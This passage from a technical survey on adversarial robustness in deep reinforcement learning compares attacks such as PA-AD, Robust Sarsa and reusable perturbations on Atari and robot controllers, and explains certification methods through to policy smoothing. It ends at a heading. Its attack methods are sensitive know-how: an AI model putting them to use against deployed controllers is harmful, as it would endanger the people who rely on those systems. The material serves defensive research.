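PA-AD's director has to output at most 18 numbers for an Atari game, because there are at most 18 actions. It also doesn't have to decide how far to push, because Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attack lies on the outer boundary of what the attacker can make the controller do. Once the attacker has chosen the right direction, it can push as far as possible without weakening the attack. However, PA-AD needs the controller's parameters for the gradient search, in addition to training in the environment.

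Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD beat earlier attacks across the Atari games and simulated robots they tested. A later comparison is less one-sided. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran six attacks on undefended controllers for four robots, at a fixed l-infinity budget for each. The average returns were:

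| Attack | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Critic | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

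The strongest attack on each robot was one that plans ahead. PA-AD did the most damage on Walker2d and Ant, and the directly learned attacker did the most on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, PA-AD did slightly less damage than Robust Sarsa, even though a perfect solution to PA-AD's training problem would be the strongest possible attack. Reinforcement learning can settle on a much weaker attack instead.

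The size of the observation explains only part of this pattern. Ant has 111 readings, which should favour PA-AD, and Hopper has only 11. But Walker2d and HalfCheetah gave opposite results with 17 readings each, although the difference on HalfCheetah was small. An evaluator who wants the lowest return therefore has to run both attacks.

### Choosing when to strike

Timing matters when an episode budget limits how many steps the attacker may perturb. Without such a limit, the attacker can perturb every step where doing so seems useful and present the true observation at the rest.

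Lin and colleagues attack only at steps where the gap between the controller's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions is above a threshold. For a DQN, they first convert the estimated returns into probabilities. With this rule, they significantly reduced the scores of DQN and A3C controllers in five Atari games while attacking 25% of the steps.

The rule requires access to the controller's outputs and works best when a strong preference for one action indicates that the choice greatly affects the return. This is plausible for a DQN, because the gap comes from differences in estimated return. A controller that directly outputs action probabilities may strongly prefer one action even when the choice hardly affects the return.

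Like PA-AD, Lin and colleagues' attack for steering a controller to a chosen state selects the actions first and the perturbations second. A video prediction model forecasts the frames that different action sequences would produce, and a planner picks a sequence that leads to the target. The attacker then perturbs each frame so that the controller takes the next action in the plan. In three of the five games, the attack reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. The quality of the plan is limited by the accuracy of the video predictions, which Lin and colleagues hoped to improve for more complicated games.

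### Computing a perturbation once and reusing it

An attack on a moving robot or a running game has to compute its perturbation before the next observation arrives. One way to save time is to compute a single perturbation and add it to many observations. Averaging the loss gradients over several frames and taking the sign of the result gives the best single l-infinity perturbation for the average loss, if the loss is close to linear.

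Xiao and colleagues tested perturbations in a driving simulator with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. Without an attack, the controller earned a reward of 571 over its first 500 frames. Adding a new one-step perturbation to every frame reduced the reward to 5.8. A single perturbation, computed from the first ten frames and added to all later ones, was nearly as effective and reduced it to 8.6.

Another experiment tested which frames to use for the calculation. One perturbation was computed from the 12 frames, among the first 60, in which the estimated returns of the available actions differed most. It left a reward of 30, about the same as a perturbation computed from all 60 frames. Using the 12 frames with the smallest differences gave a much weaker perturbation, which left a reward of 303. Selecting only two frames from the first ten also worked poorly.

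In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) do all the computation before the attacked episode begins. They record one episode and keep the states in which the choice of action seems to matter most. They then go through these states with a perturbation that starts at zero, enlarging it whenever it fails to change the action and keeping every entry within the budget. They stop when the perturbation changes 95% of the actions or when they reach a limit on the number of passes. One version adds the same pattern to each frame in the stack, so a stored frame keeps the right perturbation as it changes position.

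For a DQN playing Pong, the attacker has about 16 milliseconds per frame. Adding a precomputed pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds, after 36 to 138 seconds of preparation. Computing a new one-step attack takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is also fast enough, but the attack must rewrite frames that the controller has already stored. A search with many gradient steps could be too slow, since only about a dozen such steps fit into one frame.

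Tekgul and Marchal tested DQN, PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C) controllers on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At an l-infinity budget of 0.01, the reusable perturbations completely destroyed performance in every case except PPO on Freeway. Hussenot and colleagues had found constant l-infinity masks ineffective on Space Invaders, but they used a different controller and computed the masks differently. A budget of 0.01 is also large enough, at about 2.5 grey levels, to survive rounding.

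The reusable attacks were less efficient on robots. Tekgul and Marchal attacked PPO controllers that Zhang and colleagues had released for Walker2d and Humanoid, and needed a budget of about 0.2 to mislead them effectively. Their attack minimised $V$ at the false state, the same flawed substitute as in the Hopper comparison. Robust Sarsa had reduced the return of an undefended Walker2d controller by four fifths at a budget of 0.05. Robust Sarsa also computed a new perturbation at every step, so the choice of objective may not explain the whole difference in budget.

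### Attacks without the controller's parameters

In the driving simulator, estimating the gradient from queries worked nearly as well as computing it from the controller's parameters. At a budget of 0.05, the controller's reward was 11.9 under Xiao and colleagues' full gradient estimate, 5.8 under the white-box attack, and 45.2 under perturbations from a separately trained controller.

The attacks ranked differently on HalfCheetah at a budget of 0.005. The controller earned 8,257 when undisturbed, 2,150 under perturbations computed from another controller, 3,448 under the white-box attack and 6,174 under the estimated-gradient attack. Access to the parameters should never make the best attack weaker, so the white-box search must have been poor. It used a single gradient step, and the gradient at the true observation may have been a poor guide to the strongest perturbation.

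Fan and colleagues' attacker can't query the controller, but uses the recorded episodes and the practice environment to build three models. One scores how unlike the safe recordings a state is, another imitates a controller for the task, and the third predicts the next observation. The attacker searches for a perturbation that would make the imitation controller take an action with a bad predicted outcome, then applies it to the real controller's observation. The prediction starts from the true observation, as in the corrected critic attack, so the perturbation affects the predicted outcome only through the action.

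Fan and colleagues tested the attack in five simulated environments at three l-infinity budgets each. It caused more safety violations than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven of these it also beat two attacks that had access to the controller's own critics. At the largest budgets, violations rose from about 1 to 125 per 300-step episode in one driving task, and from 0 to 256 in one drone task.

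Much of this came from the learned safety score. To test the score's contribution, the researchers replaced it with versions trained on shuffled labels, and used the controller's own gradients so that nothing else would limit the attack. At a budget of 0.10 in the same drone task, the real score led to 267 violations per episode and the shuffled ones to 84. Random noise caused 129, so searching with a meaningless objective did less damage than adding noise at random.

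The recordings don't have to come from the attacked controller. With recordings of a different controller for the same task, the median attack caused 1.03 times as many violations. The method can fail when the recordings contain too little information about what is unsafe. Fan and colleagues didn't test environments that differed from the one used for practice.

The attack was also tested on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The attacker altered the encoded camera image and the speed readings inside the software, not the scene in front of the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, but never under random perturbations or without an attack. An attack based on the controller's own critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, because the critic's output barely changed within the budget and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

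### Comparing controllers under different attacks

The return under a given attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a better attack might reduce the return further. A robustness score therefore means little without the attack and budget used to produce it.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 results for HalfCheetah illustrate this by comparing ordinary PPO with three methods that train for robustness. SA-PPO penalises changes in action, ATLA-PPO trains against a learned attacker, and WocaR-PPO uses estimates of the worst-case return. The table gives discounted returns at an l-infinity budget of 0.20, averaged over four training runs per method.

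| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 321.8 | 280.5 | 117.1 | 22.3 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 348.5 | 347.2 | 342.5 | 337.8 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 328.3 | 295.5 | 164.5 | 86.6 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 324.3 | 324.7 | 303.2 | 287.0 |

Under random noise, all four methods have returns between 322 and 349, which gives little reason to prefer one to another. Under PA-AD, their returns range from 22 to 338. ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO perform almost equally under noise, but PA-AD reduces ATLA-PPO's return by three quarters and WocaR-PPO's by only an eighth.

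The budget also changes the ranking. At 0.05, the most damaging of the four attacks left undefended PPO with 336.7, ahead of WocaR-PPO at 324.8 and ATLA-PPO at 313.1. These gaps are small compared with the variation in the results. At 0.10, PPO fell to 168.0 and was clearly last. Someone who tested only at 0.05 could have concluded that two of the three defences did not help.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues also leaves out Robust Sarsa and the attacker that learns perturbations directly, so SA-PPO's return of 337.8 may not be close to its worst case. The returns are discounted by 0.99 per step, so the first 300 steps carry about 95% of the weight. Damage that builds up slowly would barely affect them, and they aren't comparable with the undiscounted returns that Li and colleagues report.

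Performance can collapse over a narrow range of budgets. Xiao and colleagues' reusable black-box perturbation did no harm to a HalfCheetah controller at 0.005, but at 0.01 it reduced the reward from 8,257 to 1,498. Tekgul and Marchal tested a Pong controller that Zhang and colleagues had trained for robustness at a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. At 0.01, the controller won every game 21 to 0 under all five attacks. At 0.02, its average score was between −14.6 and −21, the lowest possible, depending on the attack. But a Freeway controller trained the same way lost almost none of its score at 0.02 and kept about 70% of it at 0.05.

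## How does the norm decide what can be proved about one decision?

A certificate proves that a controller is safe for one decision, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes its action. The largest budget for which the proof works is the certified radius. A failed attack doesn't prove safety, because a better search might have succeeded.

Most certificates work with the margin, which is the score of the controller's preferred action minus the score of another action. The action can change only if some allowed perturbation brings a margin down to zero. Certifying the decision therefore requires a positive lower bound on every margin that holds for all allowed perturbations.

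Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding the exact output bounds of an ordinary network is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for most robots. Practical methods compute a bound that may be too low. A positive bound certifies the decision, but a negative one may mean either that the controller is vulnerable or that the bound is loose.

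### Passing a box through the network

The cheapest method tracks a range of possible values for every unit in the network. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a margin $m$ as its output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the usual non-linear step in these networks. At the true observation $(0.5,\, 0.3)$, the hidden units output 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6.

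Now let an l-infinity attacker move each input by up to 0.2. The first input can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second from 0.1 to 0.5. The ranges pass through the network as follows:

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.6.
2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.6.
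3. The margin is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so this method can't certify the decision. But the lowest margin the attacker can reach is 0.2, by lowering the second input to 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.3$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$. In a deeper network, such errors build up from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that interval bounds take about twice as much computation as running the network, but they combined these bounds with a tighter method because they are so loose.

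The starting box is exactly the l-infinity ball. A proof for the box also covers the l2 and l1 balls of the same radius, but it must also hold for many perturbations that an l2 or l1 attacker can't make. For the cart's four readings, the l2 ball fills 31% of the box's volume and the l1 ball only 4%.

Part of this waste is easy to avoid. Each unit in the first layer is linear in the observation before its ReLU, so its exact range follows from the dual norm of its weights. Under an l1 budget of 0.2, the sum and the difference in the example can each change by at most 0.2. The sum then stays above 0.6 and the difference below 0.4, which gives a margin of at least 0.2. From the second layer onwards, the method again tracks a separate range for each unit.

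### Replacing the network with a linear function

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the value entering a ReLU is always positive, the unit passes it on unchanged. If the value is always negative, the unit outputs zero. Both cases are already linear. If the value can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

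$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

In the example, only $h_2$ needs this treatment. With $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the upper line is $0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.15$. Putting it in place of $h_2$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75(x_1 - x_2) - 0.15 \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.15.$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of the observation, so its minimum over any norm ball has an exact formula. For coefficients $a$ and constant $c$,

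$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big( a \cdot (o + \delta) + c \big) \;=\; a \cdot o + c - \epsilon \|a\|_*.$$

The proof uses the same formula as the best linear attack. The linear function equals 0.5 at the true observation, and its coefficients have an l1 norm of 2. Under the l-infinity budget of 0.2, the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, which certifies the decision.

The bounds for the three norms, all at a budget of 0.2, are:

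| Norm | Intervals from the box | Intervals with exact first-layer ranges | Linear relaxation from the box | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| l2 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| l1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Under l1, the simple intervals with exact ranges do better than linear relaxation, because the relaxation took its range for $x_1 - x_2$ from the box. The difference can be negative in the box, but an l1 attacker with this budget can't make it negative. Everett and colleagues mention this weakness in their own method, which also starts from a box for every norm.

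For a larger example, take the gradient $(3, 4, 0, 12)$ again and suppose that the margin is 1.5. If the linear function is valid throughout the ball, the certified radius is the margin divided by the dual norm:

- l-infinity: 1.5 / 19 ≈ 0.079;
- l2: 1.5 / 13 ≈ 0.115;
- l1: 1.5 / 12 = 0.125.

In a real network, the coefficients depend on the budget, because a larger ball gives wider ranges and looser linear bounds. Finding the largest budget for which the proof works therefore requires trying several.

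A certificate with a larger radius in another norm is not necessarily stronger. The l-infinity certificate at 0.079 also covers the l2 and l1 balls of that radius. The l2 certificate at 0.115 covers an l-infinity ball of radius only 0.058, and the l1 certificate at 0.125 covers one of radius 0.031. For the Atari player, converting to an l-infinity radius means dividing an l2 radius by 168 and an l1 radius by 28,224.

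Everett and colleagues also adapt the formula to sensors with different units. They give each input its own limit $\epsilon_i$ and subtract the dual norm of the vector with entries $\epsilon_i a_i$. An input that the attacker can't change gets a limit of zero and drops out of the calculation.

### Choosing an action by its worst case

Certification of an image classifier can end with "not certified", but a controller still has to act. Everett and colleagues therefore use the bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, adds a layer to a trained DQN without changing the network.

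Norm balls are symmetric, so if the altered observation lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the true one lies within $\epsilon$ of the altered one. At each step, CARRL therefore computes a lower bound on every action's estimated return over the $\epsilon$-ball around the observation it receives, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a car's network estimates a return of 10 for driving on and 8 for braking. Over the ball of possible true states, driving on could be worth as little as 2, while braking is always worth at least 6. A plain DQN drives on and CARRL brakes. If the upper bounds are 12 for driving on and 9 for braking, the best action in the true state can be worth at most 12 − 6 = 6 more than braking. CARRL reports this difference as its certificate, which limits the loss but doesn't guarantee that the action is unchanged.

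The guarantee concerns the network's estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume to be correct. Those estimates also describe the future without further attacks.

In a test of CARRL on the pole-balancing task, where the maximum return is 200, an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.075 on all four readings reduced the plain DQN's return to 105. CARRL with a ball of radius 0.1 restored it to 200. An earlier version of the work, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead used random noise of up to 0.25, which reduced the return from 199 to 141. CARRL raised it to 180.

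Too large a ball makes the controller overly cautious. In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding another moving agent, the reward fell sharply once the assumed error in the other agent's position exceeded about 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the vehicle moved away and never reached its goal. Loose bounds contribute to this caution. In one example with a large ball, dense sampling found a lowest value of 0.3 for an action, while the proven lower bound was 0.16. For balls smaller than 0.1, however, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as the looser method more than 99% of the time.

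In Everett and colleagues' Pong experiment, the attacker moves the ball down the screen by a few pixels. CARRL runs the network on a short list of screens, one for every position where the ball could really be, which gives the exact worst case. They didn't use a norm ball. One large enough to contain all of these screens would also contain a vast number of images that the game never shows.

### How many decisions have a certificate?

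Zhang and colleagues measure certificates over an episode by the action certification rate, the share of the controller's actions that are proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget. They used linear relaxation to compute this rate for DQNs on four Atari games with an l-infinity budget of 1/255.

Two kinds of robust DQN were trained with a penalty for perturbations that could change the preferred action. One estimated the penalty with PGD attacks and the other with linear relaxation. Each score cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under a ten-step PGD attack.

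| Game | PGD training: scores | PGD training: certified | Relaxation training: scores | Relaxation training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

On Pong, the controller trained with PGD kept a perfect score under attack, but none of its actions were certified. It may still be robust. Training against attacks raises the margins under those attacks but does nothing to keep the proven bounds close to the true values. Training with linear relaxation raises the proven bounds directly, so the resulting networks are easier to certify.

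The RoadRunner controller trained with relaxation shows a milder version of the same gap. The attack did not measurably lower its score, although more than half of its actions had no certificate. Some of those actions may be impossible to change within the budget, and changing others may not lower the score.

A high rate doesn't mean that a controller plays well, either. A controller that ignores its observations has a rate of 100% at any budget. On Freeway, the fully certified controller scored 30 without an attack, compared with 33.9 for the uncertified one.

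The rate also applies only at the budget used to compute it and doesn't predict how a controller will do at larger budgets. Nie and colleagues compared Pong controllers at 1/255 and 5/255. The DQN trained by Zhang and colleagues' method had a rate of 100% at 1/255 but collapses at 5/255. A DQN trained by another method, RADIAL, had a rate of 89.5% at 1/255 but still scored a perfect 21 at 5/255.

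### Limiting how fast the output can change

Linear relaxation has to compute a new bound for every observation, whereas a single Lipschitz bound holds for all of them. A network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If the output is a margin $m$, the decision is safe up to a radius of at least $m / L$.

The constant depends on the norm. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the smallest possible constants are:

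- l-infinity: the largest row sum of absolute weights, because each row computes one output and the attacker can move all its inputs at once;
- l2: the spectral norm, which is the most by which $W$ can lengthen any vector;
- l1: the largest column sum of absolute weights, because the attacker does best by putting the whole change on one input.

A ReLU never enlarges a change in any of these norms, so the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. In the small example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for l-infinity, $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$ for l2 and 2 × 1 = 2 for l1. With a margin of 0.6, the certified radii are 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3. The true radius is 0.3 in all three norms, so the certified radius is half the true radius for l-infinity and equal to it for l2 and l1.

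In larger networks, products of spectral norms can be loose as well. They are exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Barbara and colleagues tested four ways of building Pong controllers with a fixed l2 Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalisation, the most common, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Vectors along one direction then keep their length, but those along all others may shrink, and after several layers the network may hardly respond to its input.

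With a bound of 10, the networks with spectral normalisation scored −19.4 without an attack, close to the worst possible score. The largest response to a perturbation that Barbara and colleagues could find in these networks was only 2.8 times the perturbation's size, well below the bound. Networks with Cayley layers, whose matrices preserve the length of every vector, reached a ratio of 9.0 and scored 17.8. Sandwich layers, which bound the weights and the non-linear step together, did best with a score of 19.5.

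These Sandwich networks were also much harder to attack than an ordinary network. The smallest l2 perturbation that made the controller lose was more than ten times as large (over 200 compared with 19.5), and the smallest l-infinity perturbation was about five times as large (2.08 compared with 0.38). One would expect a network with an l2 bound to benefit more against l2 attacks. But these results come from attacks, and Barbara and colleagues didn't report certified radii.

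A bound can also be too strict for the task. The best controller for swinging a pendulum upright has to switch its torque abruptly at certain positions. A bound of 3 harmed performance, but networks with a bound of 4 scored almost as well as unconstrained ones (−157 compared with −153) and kept the pendulum upright under an l2 attack that made an unconstrained network fail.

Nie and colleagues instead built a controller for l-infinity, called SortRL. Each unit in its network adds a learned offset to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed, positive and add up to no more than 1. If each input changes by at most $\epsilon$, so does each value in the sorted list, and so does the weighted sum. The network therefore has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has.

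An l-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$ can lower the best action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise any other action's score by at most $\epsilon$. The decision is safe if the gap between the top two scores is more than $2\epsilon$, so the certified radius is half the gap. Checking a decision takes a single run of the network.

Nie and colleagues report these action certification rates at 1/255:

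| Game | DQN trained by Zhang and colleagues' method | RADIAL DQN | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoadRunner | 60.2% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Pong | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |
| BankHeist | 97.6% | 98.2% | 99.7% |

The 60.2% figure for RoadRunner differs from the 47.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their own controller, so small differences between published rates deserve little weight. SortRL also did well against attacks at larger budgets, scoring 40,905 on RoadRunner at 5/255, compared with 23,820 for the RADIAL DQN.

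An l2 Lipschitz bound would be poor at certifying the same l-infinity budget. On the Atari frames, an l2 ball needs a radius of about 0.66 to contain the l-infinity ball of radius 1/255. If a network's score vector has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between two scores can change by $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the perturbation, so it must exceed 0.93 to certify the decision. SortRL needs a gap of only 0.008. This comparison exaggerates SortRL's advantage, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 is a much stricter condition in l-infinity than in l2, which makes large gaps harder to achieve.

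### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify a decision without analysing the network's weights. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a DQN by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the observation and averaging the estimated return of each action across them. The smoothed controller takes the action with the highest average, and the certificate applies to this controller, not to the original network.

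Smoothing with Gaussian noise naturally gives an l2 guarantee. A perturbation shifts the centre of the noise, and the overlap between the old and new distributions depends only on the l2 length of the shift. If the distributions overlap heavily, the network's average outputs over them can't differ much, whatever function it computes.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the certified l2 radius is

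$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$.

More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ but also blurs the observation, which brings the values of the actions closer together. For example, the values might change as follows:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Best action $q_1$ | Second-best action $q_2$ | Certified l2 radius |
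|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.047 |
| 1.0 | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0.013 |

The best amount of noise depends on the game and the controller. Wu and colleagues found that Freeway controllers tolerated a lot of noise, and they tested $\sigma$ up to 1.0 on that game. Controllers trained for robustness gained larger certified radii from more noise, but ordinary ones hardly benefited. On Pong, $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the controllers.

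The Pong radii also rose and fell in a regular pattern during play. Wu and colleagues cite the ball's flight towards the paddle as an example of when the controller is confident. An attacker who can choose when to strike would look for the low points.

The averages cannot be computed exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from random samples and allow for sampling error. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. They also have to estimate the range of the network's values from a set of example states, and they clip any output that falls outside that range.

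An l2 certificate of this kind gives little protection against an l-infinity attacker on a large image. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the top of the range that suited Pong, and rescaled values as far apart as 0.999 and 0.001, the certified l2 radius is about 0.093. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest l-infinity ball inside this l2 ball has a radius of only about 0.14 grey levels, far less than the one grey level that Zhang and colleagues certified.

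### What no method can certify

Better bounds can't remove every limit on a certificate. Suppose two true observations require different actions, and a controller acts correctly on both. Its certified radii at the two observations can't both be more than half the distance between them, because the two balls would then overlap and the controller would have to produce both actions for any observation in the overlap.

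The distance between the same two observations depends on the norm. Suppose that moving the ball in Pong changes eight of the 28,224 inputs by 0.5 each, and that the two positions call for different moves. The largest radii that a correct controller could have at both positions are:

| Norm | Distance between the observations | Largest possible radius | Budget matched to 1/255 per input |
|---|---|---|---|
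| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| l2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| l1 | 4 | 2 | 111 |

Only the l-infinity budget is far below its limit. The l2 budget is just below its limit, so certifying both decisions would require a nearly perfect network. The l1 budget is more than 50 times too large to certify both decisions of a correct controller. The high certification rates on Atari games are possible partly because the researchers chose l-infinity and a small budget.

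### From one decision to a whole episode

If every step of an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change the return either. The first action stays the same, so the environment moves to the same next state as it would without an attack. The second action is then also the same, and so on to the end of the episode. If the environment involves chance, this holds for each sequence of random events that the certificates cover.

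Zhang and colleagues' certified Pong controller met this condition in its test episodes. This doesn't prove it is safe from every possible start, because starts are partly random and nobody can test them all.

The argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate. The attacker may be able to change the action at that step and lead the controller into states that never occurred in the original episode. Even if every later step of that episode had a certificate, those certificates don't apply to the new states.

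The number of possible episodes grows quickly if one follows every action that the attacker might cause. If $n$ steps have no certificate and $m$ actions are possible at each, there may be $m^n$ sequences to check. At the BankHeist certification rate of 98.4%, an episode with 1,000 decisions has about 16 uncertified steps. Two possible actions at each of those steps give 65,536 sequences, and each new sequence can contain more uncertified steps.

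For controllers with continuous actions, one can rarely prove that the action stays the same, because almost any perturbation changes a motor command slightly. Zhang and colleagues instead prove an upper limit on how much the command can change. On five robot tasks, their training made this limit a few times smaller than in ordinary controllers. A guarantee about the return would also require knowing how the robot and its surroundings respond to every command within the limit.

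## What can be proved about a whole episode?

A controller can take some wrong actions under attack and still finish its task, so a proof about the return doesn't need a certificate for every step. The proof must assume a limit on the attacker's perturbations over the whole episode, and there is more than one way to add them up over time.

### Counting a budget over time

If a controller has 4 inputs and an episode lasts 200 steps, the attacker's perturbations together form a vector of 800 numbers. A per-step l-infinity budget of 0.01 limits each entry to 0.01 in absolute value, so the l2 norm of the whole vector is at most $0.01\sqrt{800} \approx 0.283$. An episode l2 budget of 0.283 therefore allows every perturbation that the per-step attacker can make.

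It also allows perturbations well above the per-step limit. The attacker can use the entire budget on one sensor at one step, which shifts that reading by 28 times the limit. For the pole's angle, this is a false lean of 0.283 radians, more than the failure angle of 0.21. Or the attacker can leave the other three sensors alone and shift the angle reading by 0.02 radians at every step, twice the limit.

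If both budgets use the same norm, any perturbation that stays within a per-step budget of $\epsilon$ for $H$ steps also stays within an episode budget of $\epsilon$ for l-infinity, $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ for l2 and $\epsilon H$ for l1. For l-infinity, the two budgets allow exactly the same perturbations, because the largest change in the episode is also the largest change at some step.

Control engineers similarly distinguish a signal's peak, which is its largest value, from its energy, which is the sum of its squares over time. A per-step budget limits the perturbation's peak, and an episode l2 budget limits its energy. A small constant sensor error has a low peak, but its energy grows for as long as it lasts, while a brief glitch can have a high peak and little energy.

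Dual norms again determine which attacker is stronger. Suppose the loss in return is a linear function of the 800 numbers, with gradient $w$. The peak-limited attacker can cause a loss of $0.01\|w\|_1$ and the energy-limited attacker a loss of $0.283\|w\|_2$. These losses are equal if every number has the same influence. If only one sensor reading at one step matters, an energy-limited attacker that knows which one can use its whole budget there and do 28 times as much damage as the peak-limited attacker.

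### Certifying the outcome instead of the actions

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the return under an episode l2 budget $B$. The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each new observation and acts on the result. It draws the noise once per step, so it needs no extra runs of the network.

If the attacker had to choose all its perturbations before the episode began, the proof for smoothed image classifiers would also apply here. The noise for the whole episode is one long Gaussian vector, and the attacker would shift its mean by a distance of at most $B$.

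But a real attacker can react during the episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the controller's first action reveals whether its first noisy reading was high or low. The attacker then raises the second reading if the first was high and lowers it if the first was low. The two halves of the distribution move in opposite directions, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian, and the classifier proof doesn't apply.

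Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. The original lemma considers all events that have probability $p$ under one distribution and identifies the one that is least likely under another. This event consists of the outcomes whose density under the second distribution is lowest compared with their density under the first. Here the first distribution describes episodes without an attack and the second describes episodes with one. The new proof simplifies the attacker step by step:

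1. A random attack is no better than the best fixed rule, because at least one of the random choices must do as much harm as the average.
2. An attacker with budget left over can spend it at the last step without making the worst case any better for the controller.
3. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the combined length of the last two perturbations matters in the worst case. One perturbation of that length, at the earlier of the two steps, gives the same probability.
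4. Repeating this replacement moves the whole budget onto a single number in the first observation.

All that remains is to compare two normal distributions whose centres are $B$ apart. If the episode succeeds with probability at least $p$ when there is noise but no attack, then under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. "Success" can be any event, such as a return above a chosen threshold.

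For example, let $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = B = 0.2$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, subtracting $B/\sigma = 1$ leaves 0.28, and $\Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61$, so the controller still succeeds at least 61% of the time. For 4 inputs and 200 steps, this guarantee covers every l-infinity attack with a per-step budget of up to about 0.007.

An attack that uses its entire allowed perturbation at the first step is the worst case over all possible tasks, but on a real task, a later attack may do more harm. Kumar and colleagues describe a task where this worst case occurs. The episode lasts one step, and the controller succeeds only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. The formula is exact for this task, so improving it requires more information about the task or the controller.

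Applying the formula to many thresholds gives a lower bound on the mean return. Suppose a pole-balancing episode lasts at least 100 steps with probability 0.99 and the full 200 steps with probability 0.9. If $B = \sigma$, these probabilities remain at least 0.908 and 0.611 under attack. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the mean return is at least $100 \times 0.908 + 100 \times 0.611 \approx 152$.

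### What policy smoothing certified in practice

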